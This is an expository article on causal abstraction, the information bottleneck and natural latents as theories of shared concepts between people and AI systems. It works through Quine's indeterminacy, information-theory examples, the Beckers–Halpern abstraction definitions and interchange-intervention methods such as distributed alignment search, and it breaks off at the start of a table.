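# Causal abstraction, the information bottleneck and natural latents as theories of shared concepts

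## What it would mean for two minds to share a concept

Causal abstraction, the information bottleneck and natural latents are three mathematical theories of abstraction. An abstraction is a description with fewer variables or values than the system it describes, together with a map from the system's states to the description's states. A thermometer reading is an abstraction of a room full of air molecules, and the word "dog" is an abstraction of a million-pixel photograph of a dog. The theories come from causal inference, information theory and AI alignment respectively, but all three bear on the older question of when two minds have the same concept.

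Suppose a person and a neural network that labels images both sort a pile of photographs into dogs and everything else, and neither makes a mistake. Does the network have the person's concept of a dog? We can define a concept as a variable in an agent's model of the world, such as "temperature" or "dog", that one could match with a variable in another agent's model. To answer the question, we then have to decide what "match" should mean and find out whether the variable behind the person's sorting matches the one behind the network's.

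The best vision models now match or beat human observers at classifying the distorted images in the benchmark *LAION-C* (2025). Mistakes are better evidence than correct answers of whether models and people share concepts. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when one person misclassifies a distorted image, the error predicts other people's responses better than it predicts models' responses, which suggests that people share visual features that the models do not use. But an engineer could also train a network to copy human mistakes, and we would still not know whether it shared human concepts.

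### Why agreement in behaviour does not settle it

The philosopher Quine (1960) gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *Word and Object*. One of his examples is a man with red-green colour blindness. Other people reward him for saying "red" when he looks at something red and correct him when he says it at other times, until he applies the word to much the same things as they do. They respond to red light, while he responds to red or green light combined with painfully learned cues about brightness, shape and setting, which lead him to call sunsets red but not grass. Quine compared the speakers of a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, which have the same outline but different arrangements of twigs inside.

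The colour-blind man would presumably make a mistake sooner or later. Quine made a stronger claim, that two people could share every disposition to speak, under every possible stimulation, and still mean different things. He anticipated the objection that a difference which never shows is no difference, so he restated the claim in terms of translation. Linguists could write manuals for translating the same language that all fit everything its speakers are disposed to say but are incompatible with each other.

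Quine's example is a linguist who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and writes down "rabbit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds a rival who writes down "undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is present, so is a part of one, so the speaker's yes and no answers fit both translations. The linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer wouldn't settle the question, because the rival can take the phrase the linguist translates as "is the same as" to mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

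Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the evidence fits other theories too, even though one of them may be true. Quine made a stronger claim about translation, that there is no fact about which translation manual is right. Noam Chomsky objected that translation is only underdetermined, like physics. Quine replied that the choice of manual stays open even given all the physical facts. But the only physical facts he counted as relevant to meaning were facts about behaviour. He thought it inappropriate to look inside the speaker's head even if one could, whereas anyone who compares a person with a neural network wants to look inside both.

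So the weaker claim is the one that carries over to AI. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) credit Quine with the claim that different models can make the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. How much indeterminacy remains once internal structure counts as evidence is an open question. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, a reply to Quine, argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high. Human translators manage in practice because they assume that the speaker is like them and sees rabbits rather than rabbit parts, but that assumption is in doubt for a vision model.

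Neural networks also make the thought experiment easy to build. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6, although the number in the middle differs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks, where one can transform the middle layer by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer. They could pick weights that solve a small classification task perfectly while the internal representations of the items trace the shape of an elephant. A network that must keep working while noise disturbs its weights has less freedom, because it must use representations whose pattern of similarities reflects the task. If brains and trained networks face similar pressure, similar behaviour is better evidence of similar internal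 representations than the thought experiment alone suggests.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example of two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output on every possible input, and no further input could tell the two networks apart. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search guided by people and the other from ordinary gradient training, and their inner workings look radically different.

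Agreement on a task is stronger evidence that two networks have similar representations when the task requires more information about the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similar representations as the limiting case, in which the task is to reconstruct the entire input. Two networks that agree on that task also agree on every simpler one, but if they agree only on recognizing dogs, they may have discarded quite different information about the input.

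### The mathematical tools

We can introduce the mathematics with a small photo archive, where half the pictures come from a park and half from a studio. In the park, 90% of pictures contain a dog and, independently, 90% contain grass. In the studio, both figures are 10%. S denotes the setting, D whether a picture contains a dog, and G whether it contains grass.

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about it, in bits. Half the archive's pictures contain a dog, so H(D) = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If a quarter did, H(D) would be 0.81 bits. The conditional entropy H(D|G) is the average uncertainty about D that remains once G is known. A picture with grass contains a dog 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a picture without grass contains one 18% of the time, so H(D|G) is 0.68 bits.

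Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, I(D;G) = H(D) − H(D|G) = 0.32 bits. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is the same whichever variable is known.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P. It is zero only when the two are identical. Let P be the forecast of someone who has seen the grass (82% dog) and Q the forecast of someone who has not (50%). Then D(P‖Q) = 0.82 log₂(0.82/0.5) + 0.18 log₂(0.18/0.5) = 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is the average KL divergence between the forecast after learning G and the forecast before. Swapping P and Q gives 0.38 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

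Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any further information about the other. Across the archive, 41% of pictures contain both a dog and grass, compared with the 25% expected if the two were independent. Among the park pictures alone, the share is 81%, which is exactly the 0.9 × 0.9 expected under independence. Dogs and grass are conditionally independent given the setting.

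Suppose nobody recorded the setting. An agent notices that dogs and grass go together, and explains this by supposing that there are two kinds of place. The agent is then using S as a latent variable, one that helps explain the observations but is not observed directly. In this model, S accounts for all 0.32 bits that D and G share.

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule that computes each one from its direct causes, often with some randomness. In the archive, a coin flip sets S, and S determines the probabilities of D and G. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual rule. Of the archive's pictures with grass, 82% have dogs, but pasting grass into every picture would leave the share with dogs at 50%.

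These tools let us illustrate Quine's point with a short example. Suppose Alice holds the model just described. Bob's model has no setting. Instead, a coin flip decides whether there is a dog, and the grass then matches the dog (both present or both absent) 82% of the time. Both expect 41% of pictures to contain dog and grass, 41% to contain neither, 9% to contain only a dog, and 9% only grass. The KL divergence between their predictions is zero, so no number of further pictures will favor one model over the other. Yet Alice has a variable that Bob lacks, and they disagree about interventions. If someone adds a dog to every scene before the grass is determined, Bob expects grass in 82% of the pictures and Alice expects it in 50%. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point about learned representations, which can be equivalent on observations and still differ under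 intervention.

Real agents never agree exactly, and approximate agreement is much weaker evidence that they share a representation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute one vector for the input and one for each possible label, then score each label by how well its vector lines up with the input's. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such networks give exactly equal probabilities on every input, an invertible linear map turns the input vectors of one into those of the other, provided that the vectors are varied enough to fill their space. This guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities differ slightly. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks in which the KL divergence between the output probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation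 measure of the internal vectors, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, stayed near 0.001. The construction shuffles the arrangement of the labels and lengthens their vectors, so that almost all the probability goes to the winning label and the networks differ on labels that get almost none.

In a milder case from ordinary training, two runs of the same network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One run placed trucks between automobiles and ships, the other between automobiles and horses. The KL divergence between the two runs was 1.13, which is not small, so this case shows that networks with nearly equal performance can arrange classes differently, but not that networks with near-identical predictions can.

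### Three theories and four tests

In causal abstraction, a simple causal model is an abstraction of a system if interventions on the model have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the system. In the information bottleneck, an abstraction is a compressed version of some data that keeps a chosen quantity as predictable as possible. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents, an abstraction is a latent variable that accounts for everything several parts of the world have in common and that an observer could work out from any one of those parts.

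To ground a claim that a person and an AI system share a concept, a theory has to do four things.

A theory of shared concepts has to relate two agents. If a researcher shows that part of a network behaves like a box marked "dog" in a diagram, that finding relates the network to the diagram, but not yet to a person's concept of a dog. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) asks for a definition of "concept" that goes beyond a dictionary label and lets one compare and align concepts across agents. A theory should also distinguish a full match from a relation that runs only one way. For example, if a model tracks 120 breeds of dog and a person has only the concept "dog", one can compute the person's concept from the model's variables but can't compute the breeds from the person's concept. Together, these requirements make up the two-agent test.

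The failure test requires that some possible pair of agents come out as not sharing the concept. This requirement is easy to violate because researchers usually fit a map between two systems before comparing them, and a flexible enough map fits almost anything. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how well a comparison can identify the right model after such fitting. They fitted a linear transformation of each of 20 vision models' features to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Then they generated artificial judgments from one fitted model, refitted all 20 to those, and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted them best. Even with millions of artificial judgments, it did so less than 80% of the time. Chance would be 5%, so the method is useful, but a good score after flexible fitting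 is weak evidence that a model represents things as people do.

A theory must also pass a uniqueness test by picking out one answer, or a small family of answers. If it allows many incompatible ways to match the network's variables with the person's, Quine's problem of rival translation manuals remains. Some leftover freedom is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which measure the same temperature. The invertible linear map in the result of Nielsen and colleagues is more of a concern. It preserves the information in the layer as a whole, but by itself it does not determine which direction in a thousand-dimensional space stands for "dog".

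The last test is access, which requires that someone can check the theory's conditions for a human as well as for a machine. Researchers can read, copy and overwrite every number inside a network, but they can't do this to a brain. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found a partial solution in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of a vision model responded almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. Then they asked people to sort the result into one of 16 categories. For the late stages of all ten standard vision models they tried, people did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. The method turns a condition on internal states into a prediction about behaviour that researchers can test on people. A model that passed would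 ignore nothing that people need for the task, but people might still ignore differences that matter to the model. Human answers are also noisy. Two people who see the same three pictures pick the same odd one out only about two-thirds of the time, so human data could never confirm a condition that must hold exactly.

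## Causal abstraction as Beckers and Halpern define it

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed causal model and a simple one can both accurately describe the same system. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) motivates its version of the theory with the history of cholesterol research. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran trials of diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which increases the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which reduces it. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, they have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the risk, so a causal model that contains only the total can't correctly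 predict the effects of both diets.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues compare a low-level model with a high-level one, and each model comes with a list of allowed interventions. A map τ (tau) turns each low-level state into a high-level state, for example by adding up the two kinds of cholesterol. Another map, ω (omega), turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if it makes no difference whether we intervene and then simplify, or simplify and then intervene. For every allowed intervention i,

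τ(P_L(i)) = P_H(ω(i)),

where P_L(i) is the probability distribution over low-level states after intervention i, and P_H(ω(i)) is the distribution over high-level states after the translated intervention.

Every high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, so that a person could in principle carry it out. The translation must also preserve the relation between an intervention and one that extends it. For example, in the high-level model, removing two light bulbs from a room must count as an extension of removing one of them.

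Averages can pass this test. Suppose that n inputs affect m outputs linearly, and that each input's effects on the outputs add up to the same number a. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that the average input and the average output form an exact transformation, as long as every intervention sets all the inputs, all the outputs or both. With ten inputs, five outputs and a = 2, raising the average input by 1 raises the average output by an/m = 4, however we spread the increase over the inputs. If one input had a larger total effect than the others, the change in the average output would depend on which input we raised, and the average would fail for the same reason as total cholesterol.

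### From exact transformations to τ-abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that this definition is too permissive because two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. For example, a model of an election and a model of a thermostat can meet the definition if no interventions are allowed on either and each model's background conditions are certain, so that it always ends up in the same state. One map sends every state of the election to the thermostat's actual state, and another sends every state of the thermostat to the election's actual state. There is then only one case to check, and the maps guarantee that the models agree in it.

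This example meets the condition only because of the choice of probabilities, so Beckers and Halpern required the condition to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions. They call a full specification of those conditions a context. They proved that their stronger requirement is equivalent to having a map τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts under which the two models agree context by context. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) instead proposes a framework that takes probabilities and the effects of interventions as basic and requires consistency under interventions independently of the probabilities.

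A free choice of ω also causes trouble. Suppose switch 1 controls switch 2 in one model, and the two switches are independent in another. In the first model, the only allowed interventions set switch 1. In the second, the only allowed interventions set both switches to the same position. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω translates "turn on switch 1" as "turn on both switches", each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though the switches are causally linked in only one of them. Beckers and Halpern concluded that τ should determine ω. They also required every high-level state to correspond to at least one low-level state, because otherwise the supposed abstraction could contain extra variables and be more detailed than the system.

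The map τ determines how low-level interventions translate to high-level ones. An intervention i that fixes some low-level variables leaves a set of low-level states possible, and τ maps these to a set of high-level states. If that set contains exactly the high-level states in which certain high-level variables have certain values, then i translates to the intervention that fixes those variables at those values, which Beckers and Halpern write as ω_τ(i). Otherwise, i has no high-level counterpart.

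The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level model if its allowed interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones and, for every context u and every allowed low-level intervention i,

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)).

Here M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model reaches in context u after intervention i, and M_H is defined the same way for the high-level model. The definition no longer involves probabilities.

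### An election with nine voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate their definitions with an election that has 99 voters. This example uses nine to simplify the arithmetic. Each voter votes yes or no on a proposal, which passes with at least five yes votes. The low-level model contains the nine votes and the result, and the high-level model contains the total number of yes votes and the result.

An intervention that sets all nine votes translates into one that sets the total. All 126 ways to cast exactly five yes votes translate into "set the total to 5". But setting only voter 3's vote to yes has no counterpart, because it leaves any total from 1 to 9 possible. Setting the total would leave only one number possible, and doing nothing would leave any total from 0 to 9 possible. The total is a good summary of this election because all 126 ways of casting five yes votes have the same effect on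 the result.

Now suppose that the voters live in three districts of three, and the proposal needs a majority in at least two districts. If five yes votes split 2–2–1, the proposal carries two districts and passes. If they split 3–1–1, it carries one district and fails. Both interventions translate into "set the total to 5", so in the high-level model the proposal would have to both pass and fail in the same context. No equations can do this, so the total is not an abstraction of the district election.

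Several other summaries of the district election do work. We could record the total in each district, the number of districts the proposal carries, or only whether it carries at least two.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

A modeller can make a poor summary count as an abstraction by disallowing the interventions on which it fails. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a strong abstraction, which must work for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. Every possible high-level intervention must also be the counterpart of some low-level intervention.

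Beckers and Halpern give an example of a useful τ-abstraction that isn't strong. It describes an object by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, instead of its mass, velocity and height. If we set only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible, because the velocity and height could be anything, so ω_τ maps this intervention to doing nothing. But changing the mass from 1 kg to 2 kg doubles both energies if the velocity and height stay the same. The two energies are a τ-abstraction only if we rule out such interventions, for example by always setting mass, velocity and height together.

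In another example, the low-level model is a 100-by-100 grid of black and white pixels, and the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so if the upper half is entirely black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. A high-level intervention that sets the upper count to 5,000 and the left count below 2,500 therefore corresponds to no low-level intervention.

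Constructive abstraction avoids overlaps of this kind. It is a strong abstraction in which we can divide the low-level variables into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, with perhaps a leftover cluster that τ ignores. Each high-level variable depends only on its own cluster. The abstraction that uses the vote total in the simple election is constructive, since the total depends on the nine votes and the result has its own cluster. The abstraction that uses the energies isn't constructive, because both energies depend on the mass.

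Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, and conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, subject perhaps to "a few minor technical conditions". *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. These count against the conjecture without added conditions, though suitable conditions might exclude them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) adapted constructive abstraction for the experiments described in the next section.

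### Approximate abstraction

Few scientific models are exact abstractions. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the example of El Niño, a pattern of warm water in the Pacific. Earlier researchers had reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to two variables with a few values each, and one value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The summary was informative about cause and effect, but its predictions were only roughly right.

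To measure the error, we choose a distance between high-level states, which can give more weight to the variables we care about. For each context and each allowed intervention, we compare the state we reach by intervening and then simplifying with the state we reach by simplifying and then intervening. The error of the abstraction is the largest of these distances, under whichever map τ_U makes it smallest:

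error = min over τ_U of max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))).

An error of zero means that the high-level model is an exact τ-abstraction.

The worst case can be a harsh standard. In the district election, let the distance be 1 if the high-level model gets the result wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and allow only interventions that set all nine votes. A high-level model that predicts the proposal passes whenever the total is at least five has an error of 1, because it gets the 3–1–1 splits wrong. A model that was always wrong would have the same error.

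Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error. They point out that when we set a room to 70°F, we don't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. Their intervention distribution gives the probability of each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention. They average the error over these ways and over the contexts, then take the largest average for any high-level intervention. Of the 126 ways to cast five yes votes, yes carries at least two districts in 99 and only one in 27. If all 126 are equally likely, the error for a total of five is 27/126, or 21%. It is also 21% for a total of four and zero for every other total, so the overall error is 21%. But how good the abstraction is depends on how people carry out the interventions. If campaigners usually concentrate yes votes in one district, the error for a total of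 five could be close to 100%.

A small error in the low-level model also does not guarantee a small error in the high-level one. Beckers and colleagues show that the error can grow by a factor that depends on how the two distances are related. In the election example, a low-level model that gets one vote wrong can also get the result wrong.

### Learning abstractions from limited data

These definitions let us check an abstraction if we already have both causal models, which we rarely do. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) try to learn the high-level model from low-level data. They build τ by grouping variables, such as the carbohydrates, fat and protein in a dish, and grouping their values, so that every combination with the same number of calories counts as the same value.

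They also let a model be an abstraction for some questions and not for others. In one of their examples, a drug comes in two doses and helps only wealthy patients, who have better nutrition and care and are also more likely to take both doses. Of the patients who take both, 85% recover, but only 50% would recover if doctors made everyone take both. A high-level model in which treatment causes recovery can match all the observed frequencies and still predict 85% for the intervention. Alice and Bob had the same problem with dogs and grass. Xia and Bareinboim show that a high-level model that matches the low-level one on observations will almost never match it on interventions unless we add causal assumptions.

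They also assume a diagram of which clusters of variables can influence which, and which clusters may have hidden common causes. Some questions then have the same answer in every high-level model that fits both the diagram and the data. One can work out those answers by training a neural network for each high-level variable.

This presupposes that τ never merges low-level states with different effects, which Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. If τ gives two low-level states the same value, the low-level model must produce the same high-level results from both in every context. In a simple model of cholesterol where each kind is either high or low, a person with high LDL and low HDL has a 90% chance of heart disease, and a person with low LDL and high HDL has a 10% chance. Using the sum of LDL and HDL as τ violates the condition, because the sum is the same for both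 people. Using the difference satisfies it, because the only states it merges are the one where both are high and the one where both are low, and the risk is 10% in each.

Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, note that if we don't know the low-level model and have no further knowledge, the only summary guaranteed to satisfy the condition is one that merges nothing. They give the example of a photograph and a rotated copy of it, which we can treat as the same image if the label we care about is "cat or dog", but not if it is whether the animal is lying on its side. They propose starting from changes we already know make no difference, such as rotation for the cat-or-dog label, and merging any states that a series of these changes connects. In the nine-voter election, we could start with swaps between any two votes, which leave the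 result the same, and this would give us the total. In the district version, swapping votes between districts can change the result, so this method would keep 2–2–1 and 3–1–1 separate.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, relax the condition instead. Suppose one cheap insurance plan pays 90% of claims and another pays 10%, and we merge them into the category "cheap plan". The effect of giving someone a cheap plan is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as giving them one of the two plans at random, in the proportions in which their insurance company sells them. If 80% of the cheap plans a company sells are the plan that pays 90% of claims, the chance that a claim succeeds is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If only 20% are, the chance is 26%. The high-level model, which they call a projected abstraction, therefore needs an arrow from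 the company to the success of the claim, even though the company affects claims only through the plan.

They tested the extra arrow on coloured images of handwritten digits, summarising each image only as light or dark. A model without the arrow failed to learn the right answer however much data it had. With the arrow, the error fell as the data grew and was lower than that of a model trained on the full images.

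In the district election with voters who flip fair coins, setting the total to 5 would give the proposal a 79% chance of passing under this method. Beckers and colleagues would count the other 21% as error, while Xia and Bareinboim make this uncertainty part of the model. But the answer then depends on how common the merged states are. If a company starts selling more of the bad plan, the effect of a "cheap plan" gets worse even though neither plan has changed. Two people who share the category but have experience of different companies would also disagree about its effects.

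### The case for judging abstractions by interventions

People use causal models to decide what to do, so proponents of causal abstraction think we should judge a simplified description by whether it correctly predicts the effects of our actions. A description can be compact and predict observations well but still fail this test. For example, the model of the two-dose drug fits the observed data perfectly but misleads a doctor who relies on it.

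Rubenstein and colleagues use exact transformations to decide which variables count as causes. If temperature and pressure form an exact transformation of a gas, we can predict the effect of heating it from those two variables alone and get the same answer as if we had tracked every molecule. We can then treat temperature as a cause in its own right, and "raising the temperature increases the pressure" has a definite meaning. The claim "raising total cholesterol causes heart disease" lacks such a meaning, even if total cholesterol predicts heart disease in some population.

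I find this convincing as an account of when a description is right about a system.

It is less helpful for deciding whether two agents use the same description. One observer of the district election might track the number of districts carried, and another only whether there are at least two. Both abstractions are correct, but the second can be derived from the first and not the reverse, as with the 120 breeds and "dog". Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. The definitions also take τ as given, and a later section discusses what they still establish when a researcher may choose any map.

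## Testing causal abstraction in neural networks by swapping internal states

A neural network is a causal model. Its variables are the activations of its neurons, and its weights determine how each activation is computed from earlier ones. Researchers can intervene on any of these variables, so the definitions of causal abstraction apply directly. But researchers lack the map τ from the network's internal states to high-level variables. They usually address this with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input, the base, while setting part of its internal state to the value it has when the network runs on another input, the source.

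### A worked example

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is a row of four shapes, x1 to x4, and the correct output is "true" if (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One natural algorithm checks whether x1 = x2 and whether x3 = x4, then compares the two results. But a network could give the right output on every input without computing whether x1 = x2 as a separate step. To test whether a network computes this step, we first guess which neurons hold the result.

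Let the base be pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and let the source be square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. We run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen neurons. Then we run it on the base, overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations, and let the later layers continue as usual. We make the same change to the algorithm by replacing the base's value for "x1 = x2", which is true, with the source's value, which is false. Since "x3 = x4" is also false on the base, the algorithm now compares false with false and returns "true". If the network also returns "true", it passes the test for this pair. The correct output is "false" for both original inputs, so a network can't pass by repeating its usual output for either one.

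With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two intermediate variables. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, adds another 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer compare the first pair of shapes and four others compare the second pair. They used a program to check that the network and the algorithm agree after every swap.

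The activations that an input produces are assigned the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input, so nobody has to decide beforehand which activations mean "true". If two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm's variable differs between them, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment. Activations that no input produces get no value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that it may be more natural, for neural networks, to consider only values that the model produces. However, with this restriction, we can't conclude anything about how the network would behave in a state that it never normally reaches.

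Trained networks rarely pass for every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

IIA = (swaps with the predicted output) / (swaps tested).

If the base and the source were always the same input, a swap would change nothing, and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy. When the inputs differ, a network can have perfect accuracy and a low IIA. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) gives an example with networks that use a pointer to choose which handwritten digit to report on. One could not tell from their accuracy on new images of the usual kind what they were reading from each image, but the intended causal model mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

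### Early experiments on language inference

An older way to look for a variable inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable from the network's activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes a simple case in which probes mislead. A network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One neuron holds x + y, another holds z, and a third holds x + y + z, but the output depends only on the third. A probe can predict x + y perfectly from the first neuron, although changing that neuron would never change the output.

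The same 2021 paper tested networks that decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates, and a known algorithm gave the right answers by working out how matching phrases in the two sentences are related and combining the results. After further training on this task, BERT, a pretrained language model, got 88% of new sentence pairs right, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network.

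For each step of the algorithm, the researchers searched dozens of places in each network for a state that played the role of the step's result. They sampled 1,000 examples and swapped states between them in both directions. Instead of IIA, they reported the largest set of examples within which every swap worked, and they required at least one swap in the set to change the predicted output. BERT's largest set had 383 examples and was for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". For the other steps, BERT's largest sets had 55 to 214 examples, and the LSTM's never had more than 25. Probes detected information about the object relation in nearly all the places searched, but swaps worked in only a few of them.

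This was good evidence that BERT used some of the algorithm's structure, but weaker evidence about exactly which structure. The researchers also tried a rival algorithm whose intermediate step also used the subject noun of the first sentence. It worked on 372 examples, only 11 fewer than the first algorithm.

### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 experiments assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this can fail, using a network that computes "p and q". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two hidden neurons:

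h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. Suppose we guess that h1 holds p. We take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If the guess is right, copying h1 from the source into the base should change the output to "true", because q is already true. But the sum after the swap is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

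The network does represent p, but the information is spread over both neurons because the hidden layer is a copy of the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and then reapply the rotation, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data. Let h_b and h_s be the activations of a chosen layer on the base and the source. An orthogonal matrix R expresses them in new coordinates without changing any lengths or angles, and its inverse R⁻¹ changes them back. Let P be the operation that keeps the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable and sets the others to zero. The layer's state after the swap is

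h_new = R⁻¹(P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b).

The assigned subspace takes its value from the source, and everything else keeps its value from the base. The later layers compute an output from h_new. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring this output as close as possible to the high-level model's prediction over many pairs of inputs. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so training changes only where we look for the variable.

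The researcher still has to choose the high-level model, the layer and the number of coordinates. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training separately for different numbers of coordinates, keeping the best, and computing the final score on swaps not used in training. Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the language model Alpaca, also learns the number of coordinates, using a mask that gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

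Geiger and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons per layer on hierarchical equality. In its first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that computes both equalities, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. They also tested an algorithm that stores the first object's identity and makes all the comparisons at the end. This algorithm also solves the task, but its IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three runs and from the same swaps used to train the rotation.

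Even a perfect IIA can leave open what a subspace represents. In a second experiment, BERT classified sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second". Geiger and colleagues then trained another rotation inside that subspace and split it almost perfectly into two parts, each identifying one of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network had stored the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them. Splitting the "x1 = x2" subspace in the same way gave an IIA of 51%, so there the network seems to have stored the comparison itself. If we used IIA alone to match concepts, we could attribute the concept of entailment to a network that had only stored the two words.

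Researchers usually train DAS by writing out the whole high-level algorithm and running it to get the right output for each swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that two algorithms with different inner workings get the same IIA if they predict the same outputs after the swaps. They therefore replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. For example, if the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the list contains the option labels, and the rule is that the base should get the label at the position the network chose for the source. Nobody has to know the correct answers. On a standard benchmark, this method did about as well as training on labelled swaps with the same amount of data.

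### A common framework for interpretability methods

A DAS swap overrides only part of each neuron's activation, and the rest still depends on the base input, so the swap is not an intervention in Beckers and Halpern's sense. Geiger and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to arbitrary changes of mechanism, in which a variable's new rule can be any function of its old one.

Most such changes do not amount to setting a variable. Flipping a switch, for example, differs from setting it to "on" because a second flip undoes the first, whereas setting it to "on" again changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues identify two properties of ordinary interventions: the order in which we set two different variables makes no difference, and if we set the same variable twice, only the later value counts. A family of changes with these properties behaves like a set of variables, even if the original description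 does not mention those variables. For example, setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397 and leaves the other digits alone, so we can treat the digits as separate variables inside one number. Geiger and colleagues define the features of a network similarly, as variables that we can set independently after an invertible change of description. This change can be a rotation, but they deliberately allow nonlinear changes too.

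They also generalize the worst-case and average errors of Beckers and colleagues, so that researchers can combine errors in other ways. IIA is a special case that counts each result as right or wrong and takes the average. Someone worried about safety could instead require perfect agreement on the most dangerous inputs.

Geiger and colleagues argue that most methods for studying the insides of networks are cases of causal abstraction:

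| Method | What researchers do | How it fits the framework |
|---|---|---|
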